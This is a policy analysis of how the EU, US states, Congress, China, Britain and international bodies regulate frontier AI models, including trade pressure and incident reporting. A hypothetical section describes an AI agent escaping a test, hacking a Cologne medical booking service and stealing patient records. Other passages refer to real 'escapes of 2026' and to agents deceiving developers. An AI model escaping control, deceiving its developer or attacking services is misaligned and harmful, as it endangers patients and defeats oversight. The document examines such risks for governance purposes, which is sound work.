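The American government has given its companies some reason to expect protection. In February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum that threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that his administration considered unfair to American technology companies. In August 2025, days after the EU and US published the terms of a trade deal, he threatened countries that had digital taxes or regulations with new tariffs and limits on exports of American chips.

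The threats became more specific late in the year. In November, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told EU ministers that lower tariffs on steel and aluminium depended on changes to the EU's digital rules. After the Commission fined X in December, the US trade representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies and named several possible targets, including Mistral. The State Department then barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped shape the EU's digital laws, from entering the United States.

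Washington had also objected to the Code of Practice, but most of its pressure concerned the laws on online platforms and competition, not the AI Act. The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models showed how easily Washington could cut off something Europe wanted, although it was not a response to EU regulation. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

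The Commission's public position has hardly changed. It says the EU has a sovereign right to regulate companies on its territory and that its rules treat all companies equally, wherever they come from. In the trade deal, the EU agreed to address "unjustified digital trade barriers" and promised not to introduce network fees, but made no commitment to change the AI Act. When companies asked for a pause in July 2025, a spokesman ruled it out.

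The Commission's actions have been less consistent. One reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules was that technical standards were late, but the delay also gave American companies part of what they had asked for. In September 2025 the Commission postponed a €2.95 billion competition fine against Google by several days, reportedly because the trade commissioner was worried about the negotiations, and then imposed it in full. But the duties for general-purpose models and the power to enforce them both began on schedule.

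If the Commission opens the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic that Stanciuc describes, Washington may well treat them as another trade dispute. The AI Office is poorly protected against that kind of pressure. Unlike national data protection authorities, which are by law independent of their governments, it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates the EU's trade agreements. The same commissioners might have to decide on a fine for OpenAI and a reply to a tariff threat in the same week. They could at least make it harder to accuse them of discriminating against American companies by putting the same questions to DeepSeek and Alibaba, and by announcing publicly that they had done so.

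## Can other governments' rules or an international agreement fill the gaps?

Most of the developers that the AI Office would struggle to reach have their staff, servers and bank accounts in the United States or China. Authorities there have powers the Commission lacks, such as questioning engineers or collecting a fine. How much this helps Europeans depends on what those countries' rules require and whether they cover harm abroad.

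### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU threshold. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, trained with an estimated 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, exceeds the EU threshold but not California's.

Most of the duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Unlike the AI Act, the law defines this risk with figures: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

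SB 53 is also clearer than the AI Act about models that a company keeps for itself. The framework must cover risks from internal use, and the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months. A model too dangerous to sell would therefore still appear in the company's reports. But the company assesses the risks itself, and the office has no power to test the model.

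New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The amendments added California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

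New York kept a much shorter deadline than California for reporting incidents. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* gives New York's deadline as 72 hours from the time a developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when lives are at risk. Large developers in New York must also file a statement of their ownership and contacts or face a penalty of up to $1,000 a day.

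California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company with $50 billion in annual revenue earns that in about ten minutes. The EU's maximum for the same company is about 1,500 times higher. The state laws depend more on publicity, since journalists, customers and employees can compare a company's published framework with what it does.

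### Three bills in Congress

The United States has no federal law on advanced AI models yet. In September 2026 President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In a letter to the Senate that month, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations argued that voluntary transparency would continue to fall short without binding standards.

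The administration already has considerable influence over releases. In June it used export controls to cut off two of Anthropic's models within hours. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes its current approach as effectively informal licensing. The paper also reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

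Three bills would give federal oversight a legal basis. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ in how far they go:

- The *FRONTIER Act*, from Representative Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to evaluate models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The *MONITOR Act*, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent evaluators but requires approval before a developer can release a model.
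- The *SAFE AI Act*, a draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before internal use as well as before release.

The SAFE AI Act would come closest to filling the EU's gap on internal models. It would also let the government limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow. But most of its measures would start 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in June 2027, they would not apply until December 2028.

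None of the three bills would override stricter state laws. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, included a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If Congress revived the ban without an equivalent federal duty, California officials could stop receiving reports on internal use.

### China and Britain

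China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under a technical standard from 2024, the provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and the model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of 1,000.

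This gives the Chinese authorities more control before a launch than the Commission has. But the test questions mostly concern what a chatbot tells Chinese users, including about politics, and reveal little about whether an agent can break into a computer network. The measures also exempt developers that do not serve the Chinese public, so they would not cover a model that a Chinese company used only internally or offered only to foreigners. Official guidance from 2025 discusses loss of control, but it is voluntary.

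Britain relies on agreements with developers, because UK AISI can neither demand access to a model nor block one.

| Regime | Who is covered | What they must disclose | Who may test | Who may stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Assessments and incidents, mainly to the AI Office | The AI Office and its experts; evaluators the provider chooses | The Commission, though a release needs no prior approval |
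| California | Developers above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Public framework; incidents; risks from internal use | Evaluators the developer chooses | No state authority |
| New York, from 2027 | Largely the same developers | Public framework; incidents; ownership | Evaluators the developer chooses | No state authority |
| FRONTIER and MONITOR (bills) | Developers of advanced models | Whatever the evaluations require | Independent organisations | The federal government |
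| SAFE (draft bill) | The same, including for internal use | Whatever the evaluations require | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary |
| China | Providers of generative AI services to the Chinese public | Security assessment and registration | The provider and the authorities | The Cyberspace Administration |
| UK | Nobody by law | What the developer agrees to share | UK AISI, by agreement | Nobody under a specific AI law |

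### Who could act after an attack on a European service?

Suppose a Californian developer called Elm has $5 billion in revenue and sells a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in the EU. On 1 March 2027 Elm learns that an agent running on this model has escaped from a test. The agent broke into a medical booking service in Cologne, copied 40,000 patient records and shut the service down for six hours, but nobody was hurt.

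The AI Office has the clearest powers. The model is already on the EU market, so the exemption for testing before release does not apply. If Elm has signed the Code of Practice, its first report is due by 6 March. The Office can then demand documents, test the model and order Elm to reduce the risk. The booking service must report the data breach to its data protection authority within 72 hours of discovering it, but may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

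Elm probably doesn't have to report the break-in to California, although the state could easily send someone to its offices. SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", and a break-in counts only in some cases, such as when the developer lost control of the model and someone died or was injured. Elm might also have to report if the agent had deceived it in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such deception. California could still fine Elm if Elm broke its own framework. New York adopted some of California's key definitions, so New York's 72-hour reporting deadline may not apply either.

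If the shutdown had delayed urgent treatment and injured a patient, New York and California would probably both require a report. If Elm knew about the injury from the start, its report would be due in New York by 4 March, in the EU by 6 March and in California by 16 March.

Federal officials could restrict foreign access to Elm's model, but this would cut off European customers without stopping an agent that ran on Elm's own servers. The SAFE AI Act would be more useful to the booking service because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The service might then be able to sue Elm in an American court if the final law covered victims abroad. German prosecutors would find it harder to bring a case, since hacking is a crime only if a person intended it.

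### Does compliance in one place count elsewhere?

The AI Act has no provision for accepting compliance with American, Chinese or British rules as compliance with its own duties for models. New York's law lets a state office approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk. California's law has a similar option. A future federal report could therefore replace two of Elm's three reports, but Elm would still have to send the third to Brussels.

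Full recognition would be difficult because the regimes require different things. A company could give the AI Office a detailed confidential report and still break Californian law by not publishing a framework. It could also follow SB 53 without doing any outside testing, which the Code normally requires. But companies can reuse much of the paperwork, for example by working from METR's template.

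Governments could recognise each other's tests more easily than each other's laws. Under a 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States, approved American laboratories can certify that some electronic equipment meets European requirements. The AI Act allows for similar agreements on high-risk systems but not on general-purpose models. Elm could still hire one qualified laboratory and use the results for both its Model Report and its Californian framework, although each authority would judge the results separately.

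Authorities could also share what companies tell them. Article 78 lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators if it has a confidentiality agreement with them. With such an agreement, the AI Office and the Californian authorities could check whether Elm had given both the same account. There is no public sign of such an agreement for advanced AI models.

### The EU's search for a global agreement

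On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in calling for tighter control of the most advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They wanted mandatory testing before release and enough access for outside experts to assess the risks. They also wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crossed agreed capability thresholds.

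Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore were among the signatories, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. At the UN General Assembly that week, the United States rejected any push to regulate AI, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026). European Council President António Costa told the Assembly that the UN should have a central role in setting global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026).

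France did join a smaller initiative in November, the *Paris Call for AI Safety and Security*, with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems when something goes wrong. Nichols (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, notes that Google and Meta did not sign and that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the promises. The EU can already require some of these measures by law, so the Paris Call mainly adds commitments for countries outside the EU.

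The EU renewed its push for global rules after the American midterm elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Uuk, summarising a Financial Times report, writes that the EU hopes a weakened Trump and voters' hostility to large technology companies will make a deal more likely. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to discuss global rules with Congress but expected this to take time. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the EU was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the UN.

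The election makes a federal law more likely, but it improves the chances of a treaty much less, because the president conducts international negotiations and a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. At talks in Shenzhen shortly after the election, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Chinese President Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026)).

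The United States leads its own alliance on AI supply chains, Pax Silica, and wants to turn it into a broader economic security pact. Several EU countries objected to its vague definitions and feared that it would limit their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). European governments are therefore also reluctant to sign an agreement that restricts them on terms set by another government.

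UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments on 23 November to set up a framework with independent oversight by next year. Britain, which did not sign the September statement, wants to broker an agreement during its coming G20 presidency. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) supports the plan but says the United States and China must take part.

### Canada's Technology Stability Board

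Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board is the most prominent plan for a new institution. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed an international safety organisation with his G7 counterparts in September (Karadeglija (2026), in *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*). On 3 December he called for a board to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*). The civil society letter of November asked EU leaders to support the proposal.

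The name recalls the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 created in 2009 after the financial crisis. Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired it from 2011 to 2018. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators, including those of the United States and China. It monitors risks, agrees on standards and reviews whether members apply them, but it cannot make law or fine anyone.

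A technology board like the financial one could agree on a common definition of a serious incident, and its members would then write that definition into their own laws. Elm would have one set of facts to report instead of three. But the board could not order Elm to open its servers, and a government that changed its mind could ignore the standard. Members of the financial board have postponed parts of the international banking rules.

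The FSB has already done some of this work on AI. In April 2026 it started collecting information from its members about the risks of Claude Mythos, to share with regulators and central banks (Claims Journal (2026)). It began within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. Financial authorities could start comparing what they knew without access to the model, which ENISA could not use until September.

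The institutes that test AI models also have a network, whose founding members in 2024 included the United States, Britain, Japan and Canada, with the AI Office representing the EU, but not China. In an early joint exercise, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and found that small differences in method could affect the results. This would be a serious problem for an agreement with capability thresholds, because a government could dispute a result by running the test differently. Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the European Parliament in October that the EU wants to expand joint work on evaluation, verification and peer review (Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). The network can help governments agree on methods, but it doesn't give them the right to test a foreign model.

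### Will rival states accept limits?

The case against a binding agreement is that each side has a great deal to gain from breaking it. If *G* is the gain from cheating, *L* the loss if others find out, and *p* the probability that they do, a state acting only in its own interest will comply when:

p × L > G

If the chance of detecting a violation is 10%, the loss from being caught has to be more than ten times the gain from cheating to deter it. Governments that expect advanced AI to decide economic and military competition will consider that gain very large. Raising the chance of detection would require inspections of data centres, and neither the US nor China has shown any willingness to let the other inspect its most important ones. A limit on training therefore seems unlikely soon, even if Xi's support for cooperation is sincere.

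By the same calculation, sharing information about incidents is much more attractive. A government gains little by hiding that an agent has attacked a foreign hospital, and the victim may discover the attack anyway. A warning also burdens a developer much less than a pause in training.

Countries also depend on the same infrastructure. Bank of England Governor Andrew Bailey told the G20 that the risks of advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). An AI agent that exploits a flaw in a widely used operating system can attack banks in Frankfurt, New York and Shanghai. In early December, after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, the US National Security Agency urged immediate upgrades to cryptography, which protects communications in every country. Governments will still want to keep some flaws secret for their own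 spies, so an agreement would probably cover attacks that have happened more fully than flaws that nobody has exploited yet.

Nuclear accidents may be a better precedent for an international agreement on AI than nuclear weapons, which several members of the European Parliament compared with AI in October. After the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention that requires countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The convention did not limit how many reactors they could build, and it left reports of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary.

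Chernobyl also supports the argument in Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. The escapes of 2026 led to many joint statements but no treaty. A notification agreement would be the easiest agreement to reach before something worse happens, and it could cover developers that sell nothing in Europe. The developer's own government would then tell the AI Office about an attack, but the AI Office would still depend on that government to make the developer fix the cause.
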